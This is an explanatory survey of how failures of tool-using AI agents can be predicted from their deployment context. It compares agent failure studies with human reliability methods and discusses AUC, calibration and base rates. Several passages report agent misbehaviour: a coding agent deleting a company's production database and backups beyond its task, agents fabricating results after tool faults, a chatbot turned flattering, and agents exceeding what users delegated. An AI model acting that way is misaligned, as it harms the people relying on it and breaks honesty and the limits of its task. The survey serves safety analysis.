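# Predicting failures of tool-using AI agents from their deployment context

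## What does it mean to predict an agent's failure from its context?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses calls to tools that may search a database, run code, open a web page or make a payment. The model reads each result and chooses the next call until it finishes the task or gives up. Much can go wrong that has little to do with how capable the model is. For example, a database may return only half of its rows, a service may reject a request, or a web page may contain false information.

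Predicting an agent's failure from its context means using facts about the setting it works in to estimate how likely it is to fail and in what way. Insurers make similar estimates about drivers. They can predict fairly well how many of a thousand young drivers will crash in a year, but not which ones. How well an agent's failures can be predicted also depends on what is being predicted, such as the failure rate across many tasks or the outcome of a particular task.

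### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that it charged her twice for a kettle and asks for one payment back. The shop has an agent that handles such requests. The case is invented, but *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a duplicate charge as its leading example.

1. The task arrives: the customer's message, together with the shop's standing instructions. Context enters at once. The message may not say which order she means, and the instructions may not cover her case.
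2. The harness builds a prompt. The harness (many papers call it a scaffold) is the code around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Context enters through the tools the shop has connected, the way it describes them, and the permissions it grants.
3. The model chooses a tool call, a search for the customer's recent charges, and the harness runs it. The service may be down, or may refuse because the agent has sent too many requests that hour.
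4. The tool output comes back: two charges of £38 on the same day. This is the widest opening for context, since the model has no other view of the shop's accounts. The list may be cut short or out of date, or may contain text that an outsider planted to redirect the agent.
5. The model chooses the next action, a refund of £38. Lin and colleagues call a tool call of this sort, one that changes something outside the conversation, a consequential action. The surroundings matter here as well. If the refund tool has a built-in check against paying twice, a mistake ends in an error message. Without the check, the money goes out.
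6. The refund tool returns a receipt, or perhaps a timeout. After a timeout the agent may try again without any sign of whether the first payment went through. Finally it writes to the customer and the run ends, leaving behind a trajectory, the ordered record of messages, calls and outputs.

### What counts as context

The agent can fail here if its search tool reads a copy of the accounts that refreshes only at midnight. If a clerk refunds one of the charges by hand at nine in the morning, the agent will still find two charges and no refund at eleven, and will issue a second refund.

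The delay in the records is a context feature: a property of the task, tools, information or environment that somebody can observe without knowing how the run ends. The shop's engineers could have written it down before any customer complained. The model's readiness to pay after a single search is a property of the model, and goes with it to every other shop. The second payment is the error itself, the thing to predict. (Safety researchers would call the delay a latent condition and the payment an active failure.)

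*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system, contextual and cognitive factors. The contextual factors are the task definition, the tools and the information. In one example, a support agent usually gives accurate advice based on a customer's order history, but sometimes a rate limit blocks the history and the agent falls back on generic advice, even though the model hasn't changed. The paper classes standing prompts and harness code as system factors because they stay the same from one use to the next, but it acknowledges that the line can blur. A workable rule is to count as context whatever a deployer can change without replacing the model or rewriting the harness, such as the data, the permissions and the list of tools.

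The effect of the harness varies across studies. Lin and colleagues ran five models, each in two harnesses, on 656 cases. Changing the harness moved the share of fully correct cases by 2 to 5.5 percentage points, while in the one harness that all five models shared, that share ranged from 41% to 64% across models. The harness had a larger effect in other tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing a single harness setting shifted one model's score by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the noise in a single trial was of the same order, at 0.133. In coding, the harness seems to be losing importance. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that the gap between harnesses running the same model shrank from 19.4 points to 0.9 over three generations of Claude models.

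Still, a prediction should be about a model and harness together. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how consistent rankings on nine benchmarks would be under new test conditions, with 1 as perfect. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

Testers also need to define failure before they measure its rate, because the same run can pass under one rule and fail under another. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong charge but refunds the right one, and both are for the same amount. A test that checks only the final state of the accounts records a success. Lin and colleagues record a failure, because the agent never observed the facts that justified the refund, even though those facts were true in the environment.

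### The rate, the form and the single run

A manager deciding whether to let the agent work from day-old records wants to know how many of the next thousand refund requests will go wrong. Context features suit this question because they, like the failure rate, describe a whole class of runs.

How an agent fails is separate from how often it fails, and a context that causes more failures can also make them easier to notice. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs of four agents. They sorted the results into correct answers, fabrications (a wrong or unsupported result stated as fact) and honest failures, in which the agent gave no result or reported that it could not get one. When the system denied the agent permission to read a file, 6.6% of runs ended correctly, 78.1% were honest failures and 15.3% were fabrications.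 When the tool returned part of the data as if it were the whole, 39.5% ended correctly, 22.2% were honest failures and 38.3% were fabrications. A shop might well prefer the first context despite its higher failure rate, because staff would know about most of the failures.

A prediction can also be about the outcome of one particular run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) points out that capability alone doesn't determine this outcome, since the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. On 41% of the tasks for one model and 35% for the other, the ten attempts included both successes and failures. Because features shared by all ten attempts can't distinguish the successes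 from the failures, the difference must come from something that varied between runs, such as a search timing out or the model making a different early choice.

According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, knowledge about tasks helps in deciding where to spend computation, but deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires evidence about that run.

### Base rates and measures

Suppose an agent fails in 5% of ordinary deployments and in 30% of those with a certain flaw, such as the day-old records, and that 2% of deployments have the flaw. In 10,000 deployments with one run each, the 200 flawed ones produce 60 failures and the 9,800 ordinary ones produce 490. That makes 550 failures, an overall rate of 5.5%, and about 11% of them occur in flawed deployments. At the ordinary rate, 10 of the 60 failures in flawed deployments would have happened anyway, so the flaw adds only 50.

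So a feature can multiply the risk of failure by six and still miss nearly nine failures in ten, because the flaw it marks has a low base rate, meaning that the flaw is rare. The table compares the same flaw, with the same effect, when it is rare and when it is common.

| | Flaw in 2% of deployments | Flaw in 50% of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without and with the flaw | 5% and 30% | 5% and 30% |
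| Overall failure rate | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| Share of all failures that occur where the flaw is present | 11% | 86% |
| AUC of a predictor that checks only for the flaw | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance explained | 2.4% | 11% |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC is low for the rare flaw because in most pairs of one failed run and one successful run, neither has the flaw, so the predictor can only rank them at random.

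The same problem occurs in medicine. *Pre-treatment vitamin D insufficiency predicts severe paclitaxel-induced sensory neuropathy*, a study of nerve damage from a cancer drug, reports an odds ratio of 6.72 for patients short of vitamin D but an AUC of only 0.554. The odds ratio is the odds of harm with a feature divided by the odds without it, and for the agent's flaw it is about 8. When failures are rare, even a predictor with a respectable AUC can produce mostly false alarms. In *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009) built a genetic predictor of an eye disease with an AUC of 0.79. In a population where 5.5% have the disease, the same as the agent's overall failure rate, only 12% of the people it marked as high-risk would be ill.

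Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A predictor that assigns 30% to flawed deployments and 5% to the rest, matching their failure rates, is perfectly calibrated. So is one that assigns the overall rate of 5.5% to every deployment, although it cannot rank them. Doubling the first predictor's probabilities to 60% and 10% leaves its AUC unchanged but makes it poorly calibrated. A manager estimating how many refunds to set money aside for needs calibrated probabilities, while someone who can inspect only the riskiest tenth of runs can rely on a good ranking alone.

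The share of variance explained is the part of the spread in outcomes that is associated with differences in a feature. If a failure is scored as 1 and a success as 0, the total variance is 0.055 × 0.945, and the part due to the flaw is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.25², which is 2.4% of the total. Small shares are normal for yes-or-no outcomes, and a feature with a large effect can still explain only a small share. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, fabrication ranged from 6.1% of runs under the mildest fault to 38.3% under the worst, again about a sixfold difference, but the type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication. The choice of model explained 3.8%.

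Such shares of variance also depend on what a study varied. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attributed about 70% of the variance in one collection of runs to differences between model-task pairs, but that collection included 17 models and tasks of very unequal difficulty. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates differences between configurations from run-to-run noise, and subtracts each task's average score before combining tasks. Without that step, differences in task difficulty would look like differences between configurations.

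AUC has the same weakness, which is a serious problem here. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, failing once on the easy one and nine times on the hard one. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, it would rank 81 correctly, because the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one. It would rank one pair backwards, and the other 18 would be ties between runs of the same task, which each count as half. Its AUC would be 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each task.

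On a large benchmark the ties almost vanish. If *w* is the fraction of pairs that come from the same model and task, then

pooled AUC = *w* × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUC across tasks),

and in the collections they studied *w* was never above 0.0007. (In collections with several models, "across tasks" includes pairs from different models.) On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that relied only on past failure rates reached a pooled AUC of 0.945 and stayed at 0.500 within tasks. A figure like 0.945 may be excellent news about the rate and no news at all about the single run.

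### Correlations in logs and controlled differences

Much of the evidence about agents comes from logs of past runs, where features of the deployment context occur together. Shops with day-old records may also have old software and unusual refund rules. If the agent fails more often in those shops, any of these features, or a combination of them, may be the cause.

Run length shows how badly this can mislead. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Hard tasks take more steps whatever the outcome, so this difference doesn't show that a long run is going badly. When they compared runs on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. As they acknowledge, those runs come from different agents, and the better agents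 may simply be more thorough. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, using other data, held both the model and the task fixed. The length of the run so far then gave an AUC of 0.502 to 0.503, about the same as chance.

Logs also include the end of each run, and information about the end can leak into a prediction. A predictor that reads the first quarter of a run, for example, depends on the run's total length, which isn't known until the run is over. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure monitor, its AUC was 0.63 at the one-quarter mark and 0.57 after a similar number of steps fixed in advance. Logs can also leave out relevant facts. Ezell and colleagues note that a record of browser screens may not show what a user or an agent agreed to in an earlier session. Analysts can't hold such facts constant if they weren't recorded.

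An experimenter who sets the feature avoids most of this. They can run the same agent on the same refund requests with current records and with day-old ones, often enough to average out the noise. The difference between the two failure rates is the effect of the delay, since nothing else differs systematically. Kaynar and colleagues varied the content of a faulty tool output in this way, keeping the point of the fault unchanged. The share of runs that ended correctly was 42.0% with misleading partial data and 55.6% with a valid but empty result.

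That difference is specific to the agents and tasks in the experiment, and a newer model may react differently. An experiment can measure the failure rates in the worked example, 5% and 30%, but the share of deployments with the flaw, 2%, has to be counted from logs of real deployments. At that share, repairing the flaw lowers the overall failure rate by half a percentage point, compared with 12.5 points at the share in the table's other column.

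## How is human error predicted from working conditions?

The earliest attempts to predict failures from working conditions were about people, such as power station operators, pilots, train drivers and nurses. Psychologists wanted to know what kind of error a situation tends to provoke. Engineers needed the probability of an error, because a risk assessment that covers only the equipment misses the operator, one of the most likely sources of failure.

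### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors by whether the fault was in the plan or in how it was carried out. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip, while a nurse who gives a dose late because she forgot has had a lapse. Mistakes occur when someone does what they intended but the plan itself was wrong. They can be rule-based, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease, or knowledge-based, as when a junior doctor doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment at all.

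Reason ties each form of error to a kind of situation. Slips and lapses happen during routine work in familiar surroundings, when attention is elsewhere. Rule-based mistakes happen when a problem looks like one the person has trained for. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in novel situations, where Reason considers some kind of error certain. Smaller features of a situation can also lead to errors. After an interruption, someone may repeat a step or skip one they wrongly believe they have done. Stress and fatigue make errors more likely, but are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause them.

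A children's game shows how strongly earlier answers can pull people toward a mistake. One player asks another a series of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", then asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people answer "yolk", although nearly all of them know that the yolk is the yellow part.

The chapter's best evidence comes from British studies of trains that passed a red signal, which found that a very large share of cases occurred at a relatively small number of signals. Different drivers made the same error at these signals, which suggests that the signals were badly placed or hard to see rather than that the drivers were careless. A proper comparison would also allow for how many trains approach each signal at red. An engineer who knew which signals these were could predict where the next such error was likely to happen.

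### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, shifts the focus from the person to the organisation. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the plant, and its effect is usually short-lived. The latent conditions behind it are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers built into the system earlier, sometimes through reasonable decisions. They can lie dormant for years before they do harm, either by provoking errors, as understaffing does, or by weakening the defences that should catch errors, as an untrustworthy alarm does.

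Reason pictures each defence, such as an alarm, check or procedure, as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident normally happens only when holes in several slices line up.

An invented example shows why latent conditions matter. Suppose a hospital has three checks on every prescription, and each check misses one error in ten. If the checks fail independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that one shift in ten is short-staffed, and that each check misses half of the errors on those shifts and about 5.6% on the others. Each check still misses one error in ten on average, but about one error in 80 now reaches a patient, because short staffing weakens all three checks at once. Measuring each check's average miss rate separately would not reveal the change.

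Reason thought that an organisation could find and repair latent conditions before an accident, but that the specific form of an active failure is often hard to foresee. This is compatible with his view that errors take recurrent, predictable forms, as long as the prediction stays general. A manager can foresee that tired staff working with look-alike drug bottles will sometimes pick up the wrong one, but not who will do it, when, or with which drug.

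### Four levels for accident investigators

The Swiss cheese model doesn't define slices or holes precisely enough to count them, and health-care safety staff interpret its parts quite differently. Aviation accident databases recorded human error in forms that made it hard to analyse, so Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a fixed set of categories for investigators. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues trace its four levels to Reason's theory. The table lists the main categories, using the descriptions in *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* for the lower two levels.

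| Level | What investigators look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors in routine work, decision errors, perceptual errors; routine and exceptional rule-breaking |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Poor lighting, layout or equipment; poor communication, coordination or planning; staff unfit for duty |
| Supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, known problems left uncorrected, rule-breaking by supervisors |
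| Organisational influences | Resources, organisational climate, procedures and schedules |

An investigator starts with the act and works upwards. If a nurse gave the wrong drug, the investigator asks whether the light was poor, then whether a supervisor knew, then why nobody had paid for a new light. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* applied the scheme to 37 events at one hospital. The most frequent factor at each level, from the bottom up, was decision errors (48%), physical or mental limitations (37%), failure to correct problems (40%) and organisational processes (48%).

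Such figures can help the hospital decide what to fix, but they can't be used as predictions, because HFACS classifies only events that have already gone wrong. If organisational processes were also poor on 48% of the days without an incident, poor processes would not help predict one. To find out, the hospital would have to classify those days too.

### From conditions to a probability

In human reliability analysis (HRA), an analyst estimates the probability of error in a task before anyone has performed it under the conditions in question.

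The best-known early method is Alan Swain's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which dates from the 1960s. The analyst breaks a job into steps that either succeed or fail, gives each step a nominal error probability, and adjusts it with tabulated performance-shaping factors such as stress and experience (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *TEAM-SimHRA*). An event tree combines the steps into a probability for the whole job.

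THERP also accounts for one error making another more likely. Suppose an operator sets a valve and a colleague checks it, and each would err once in 100 times when working alone. If their errors were independent, both would err once in 10,000 times. But the colleague may trust the operator and only glance at the valve. For what THERP calls moderate dependence, the probability that the second person errs after the first has erred is (1 + 6*N*)/7, where *N* is the second person's ordinary error probability. When *N* is 0.01, this is about 0.15, so both err about 15 times in 10,000.

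Breaking a job into dozens of steps takes a long time. Jerry Williams, an engineer at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, wanted something faster that engineers could use themselves. Williams (1988), in *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error*, described the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which treats the task as a whole. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect, the most it can multiply the probability of error. The analyst judges how much of that effect is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is

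*P* = *P*₀ × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *a*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *a*₂ + 1] × …

where *P*₀ is the nominal probability, *E* is the maximum effect of a condition and *a* is its assessed proportion. The subtraction and addition of 1 make the formula behave sensibly at both ends. A condition with a proportion of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, and a condition with a proportion of 1 multiplies it by the full effect.

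Suppose a pharmacy technician checks labels on drug bags, a routine, well-practised task with a nominal error probability of 0.02. One evening the order includes a drug she has rarely seen, and the printer is running out of ink. The analyst counts the rare drug as unfamiliarity and the low ink as a poor signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the information she needs is hard to pick out.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Assessed proportion | Resulting factor |
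|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 0.1 | (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6 |
| Poor signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 0.2 | (10 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8 |

The estimate is 0.02 × 2.6 × 2.8, or about 0.15. Both maximum effects come from Williams's original list, but the analyst judges the proportions, and the result depends heavily on them. A colleague who thought conditions that evening were rather worse and chose proportions of 0.3 and 0.4 would get 0.53.

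The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a simpler method for its own risk models, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis). It starts from a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight factors, including the time available, stress, complexity, training and procedures, and multiplies by a fixed number for each rating. With several bad ratings the product can pass 1, which no probability can do. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses

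*P* = *P*₀*M* / [*P*₀(*M* − 1) + 1]

where *M* is the product of the multipliers. If three factors of 2, 5 and 10 apply to a diagnosis, *M* is 100. Simple multiplication would give a probability of 1, certain failure, while the corrected formula gives 0.50.

### The evidence behind the multipliers

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) checked HEART's conditions against later research, thirty years after HEART first appeared. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers and kept the 180 that measured errors under one of the conditions, had at least ten participants per group, and studied people representative of the working population.

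They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their multipliers were fit for purpose. This is limited support, because they also kept a multiplier when they found no new evidence about it. For example, they kept "a conflict of short term and long term objectives" although nobody had studied it systematically. They raised the other six multipliers, with the largest change for inconsistent displays and procedures, from 1.2 to 3. They also added two conditions, distraction (up to 4) and time of day (2.4 between the best hour and the worst).

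Even where data existed, the multipliers involved judgement, because Bell and Williams estimated a worst case from how the results clustered. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company paid part of the cost. Still, the order of the conditions seems more reliable than the exact multipliers. Time pressure multiplies the probability of error by about 11 and boredom by about 1.4, so only a very large correction would reverse their order.

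### How well do the methods predict?

Predictions can be wrong even when the multipliers are plausible, because an analyst can choose the wrong task type or misjudge the proportions. Boring, Tran and colleagues point out in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that the methods differ so much in scope, approach and underlying models that only an empirical comparison can show which are valid.

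In 1997, Barry Kirwan, Richard Kennedy and Sally Taylor-Adams published a test in which 30 practising analysts estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates only the researchers knew. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from British Nuclear Fuels. Across all three methods, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real value and 38% were within a factor of three. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the real values.

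A factor of ten is such a wide margin that an estimate of 0.15 would count as accurate if the true figure were anywhere from 0.015 to 1. For the pharmacy, the lowest rate in that range would be a nuisance and the highest would be a crisis. The correlations are more encouraging, but an analyst can get one just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, because HEART's nominal values alone run from 0.00002 to 0.55.

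The International HRA Empirical Study came closer to testing whether analysts can predict what happens when the same task gets harder. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, this study and a later American one aimed to compare the methods' predictions with how real operators performed in simulated nuclear accidents. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, while separate teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. NRC (2011) reports on the second of the study's three phases.

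In one accident scenario, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator within a time limit. One of 14 crews failed in the basic version. Seven of the 14 failed in a harder version, where a second fault hid the usual signs of a burst tube. The crews had the same training in both versions, so the change in conditions greatly increased the failure rate.

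The analysts were less successful at estimating failure probabilities. Their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and 14 crews in the simulator were too few to show which estimates were right. One failure in 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 34%, and many estimates in a plant's risk assessment are below 1%. The study was better suited to checking whether analysts had identified which actions were hard and why.

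Most methods had only one team in that study, so a poor prediction could be due to either the method or the people using it. The American study had nine teams, with at least two for each of its main methods. Teams using the same method still reached substantially different results, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how analysts interpret the situation before they apply any multipliers.

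### Is error the right thing to predict?

Some safety researchers think this approach rests on a mistaken premise. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that investigators judge an action by an outcome that the person couldn't see. Once they know that the patient died, the faint label looks like an obvious warning, but at the time it was one of a hundred labels, and the technician did what made sense given what she knew and was trying to do. A 1994 report published by CSERIAC, a US military centre for ergonomics research, had already shifted attention from practitioners at the "sharp end" to the organisations and designers at the "blunt end", who shape what practitioners see and do. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, likewise call the term "human error" biased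 because it tends to hide how a system works or fails.

This criticism applies strongly to HFACS, because its users always know that something went wrong. It applies less to HRA, where the analyst can define success before anyone acts. For example, the Halden researchers set their time limits without knowing how any particular crew would perform.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, makes the deeper objection that successes and failures both come from the adjustments people constantly make to fit their work to the time and equipment they have. A nurse who skips a second check on a busy ward gets everyone their medicine on time, day after day. When a patient eventually comes to harm, an investigator calls the same shortcut a violation. If Hollnagel is right, an analyst who counts shortcuts only among accidents will overrate their danger and miss their benefits. Reason accepted much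 of this. He described human variability, in the form of timely adjustments to changing events, as one of the most important safeguards in organisations with few accidents, such as nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents can happen without any part failing. If the pharmacy switches to a stronger vial while the ward keeps using its old dosing chart, patients can receive too much even though everybody follows their own procedure. An analyst who estimated each person's probability of error could find them all low. Leveson would have the analyst look instead for missing controls, such as a rule that the pharmacy must tell the ward about new strengths. HRA practitioners can answer that a careful analyst would notice the chart too, and many of them regard such discoveries, rather than the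 probabilities, as the main benefit of the analysis.

The multipliers in HEART and SPAR-H give each condition the same effect regardless of the other conditions. Xiao and colleagues object that conditions interact and change during an event. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the crew misunderstood the reactor's state for nearly 138 minutes despite contradictory evidence, and a fixed multiplier for stress cannot represent how their stress and misunderstanding worsened each other. Xiao and colleagues also object that the standard methods analyze a single operator, when the crew's communication also failed. Hollnagel's own method, CREAM, adjusts some working conditions for the state of others and gives a broad range of probabilities rather than a single figure.

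HEART can produce probabilities above 1 at the extremes. If unfamiliarity and time pressure both applied in full to the label check, the formula would give 0.02 × 17 × 11 = 3.74, and the analyst would have to cap it at 1. Bell and Williams consider the size of the effects an open question, but not whether the conditions matter or how they rank. The NRC has begun to collect the missing evidence, and its data tables now include one on the combined effects of several factors.

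Whether the effects of working conditions multiply or add matters even to a manager who ignores the absolute figures and only wants to know what to fix. If they multiply, a new ink cartridge on the evening with the unfamiliar drug would cut the technician's error probability from 0.146 to 0.052. That is a fall of 64%, and the percentage would be the same even if the nominal probability of 0.02 were wrong by a factor of ten. If the effects add, the probability starts at 0.088 and replacing the cartridge cuts it by only 41%.

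## What kinds of failure do agents show, and can they be told apart reliably?

Researchers have to decide which failures are of the same kind before they can count or predict them, and they haven't agreed on a list for agents. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named categories of error from 27 papers in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, then merged them into six groups. The categories vary partly because they come from different material, including test runs, news reports and expert analyses of what might go wrong.

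### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues, like the designers of HFACS, treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors make an agent prone to fail, contextual factors trigger the failure, and cognitive errors are the last step before the harm.

The system factors are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the harness, and the system prompt (the text a developer adds to every use of an agent). In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok raised a political topic in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt. Even developers can struggle to identify such causes. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025, the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

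The table lists what can go wrong in each group of contextual factors.

| Group | What can be wrong |
|---|---|
| Task definition | Vague instructions, such as a request for a "concise" summary with no length; too little time, money or computation; conflicting instructions |
| Tools | A tool is unavailable or broken, hides its errors from the agent, gives more access than the task needs, or is open to attack |
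| Information | The facts are missing, out of reach, false, outdated or vague; the sources contain sensitive data or planted instructions |

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors by four functions that an agent performs in order: observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Their example is a coding assistant that uses Stripe, a payment service, to add payments to a website. It makes an observation error if it overlooks an existing payment route in the code and plans a duplicate. It makes an understanding error if it doesn't grasp that subscribers pay repeatedly, and so writes no code to bill them again. It makes a decision error if it builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer ready-made one, and an action error if it leaves out error handling. These names describe flaws in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

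### One incident and the records it needs

In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and volume-level backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent was running in the code editor Cursor and working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It used an access token for Railway, a hosting service. The token was for managing domain names, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data.

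The clearest contextual factor is a tool with far more access than the task needed. Poor visibility may be another, since the token's stated purpose didn't indicate what it could do. A possible system factor is that the harness ran the deletion without a check to distinguish test data from live data.

The cognitive error is harder to identify because the account that Wang and colleagues give fits four possibilities. The agent may never have looked at which system the token controlled (observation), or it may have seen a production label and still mistaken the data for the test copy (understanding). It may have known that the data were live and gone ahead (decision), or meant to act on the test copy and entered the wrong identifier (action). The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", but a model can generate a plausible confession without access to what produced the earlier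 action. Ezell and colleagues warn that even reasoning written before an action doesn't always reflect how the model chose that action.

The "principles" in that confession could belong to two classes. If they were in a rules file that the company loaded into every session, they would be a system factor, because they never change between tasks, but also a contextual factor, because the company could rewrite them itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing the class that best points to a fix. That is sensible for repairing a system, but it makes counting harder, because two investigators with different fixes in mind will put the same fact in different classes.

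An investigator would need the following records to choose among these explanations.

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| What were the agent's task and rules? | System prompt, user's messages, files loaded into the prompt |
| What could the token do, and how did the agent get it? | Tool documentation, permissions, source of the credentials |
| Could the agent have known that the data were live? | Every tool output, with times |
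| What was it trying to do? | Reasoning trace and exact tool calls |
| Did the harness ask anyone for approval? | Logs of the harness's filters and approval prompts |
| What did the deletion change? | State of the database and backups before and after, error messages |
| Would it happen again? | Model and harness versions, change logs, settings, access to the same model |

Few investigators outside the companies involved can get all of this, and developers may delete it quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing.

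### Labels for test runs

A tester can label failures much more narrowly, because they have the whole trajectory and know the right answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned an invented value that contradicted what the model had probably memorised. The other 250 needed no tool.

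A model might be asked for the maximum dose of a drug when its training data suggest 40 milligrams and the tool returns 35. If the model answers 40 without calling the tool, it has skipped the tool. If it calls the tool and still answers 40, it has ignored the result. If it reports 35 but adds details of a clinical trial that were not in the tool's result, it has fabricated output. The fourth label, needless tool use, applies when a model calls a tool for a question it should answer directly.

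The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used tools cleanly on 86.3% of the questions that needed them, and in most of its failures it skipped the tool. The labels are more informative for lower-ranked models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B had similar clean rates, 65.3% and 62.6%, but on questions that needed no tool, Qwen never called one, while Llama did 77.7% of the time. Both models are old, so the contrast is more useful for illustrating the labels than for judging current agents.

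The same label can mean different things in different schemes. Kaynar and colleagues would count the wrong answer of 40 as a fabrication, but Soni uses the term only for invented additions, so the two studies' fabrication rates aren't comparable.

The most widely used scheme for classifying failures in teams of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes MAST as sorting 1,642 runs from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes. These modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) gives examples such as a team with no rule for when to stop and an agent that ignores another's input.

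The MAST failure modes partly reflect the systems they came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their own private records. Three MAST modes, including a conversation that restarts and loses its history, didn't arise there, while some failures matched no MAST mode. Researchers who use MAST also interpret its codes differently. *LumiMAS* (2025) defines mode 2.4 as withholding information from other agents, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same code for agents that interpret the same target differently.

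### Labels for incidents and imagined failures

Public incidents include harms that tests rarely cover, especially harms to people. Wang and colleagues took 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorted them into 12 modes, based on what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. One incident can have several modes. The most common mode was boundary violation, in which an agent does more than its user understood they had delegated (261 incidents). In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it.

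They also coded how much the agent did on its own. In 453 incidents the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy), and in 242 the agent took the lead (high autonomy). All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure was usually a faulty document, such as a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained invented references. At high autonomy, the error could spread through later steps. For example, Lovable's app-building agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

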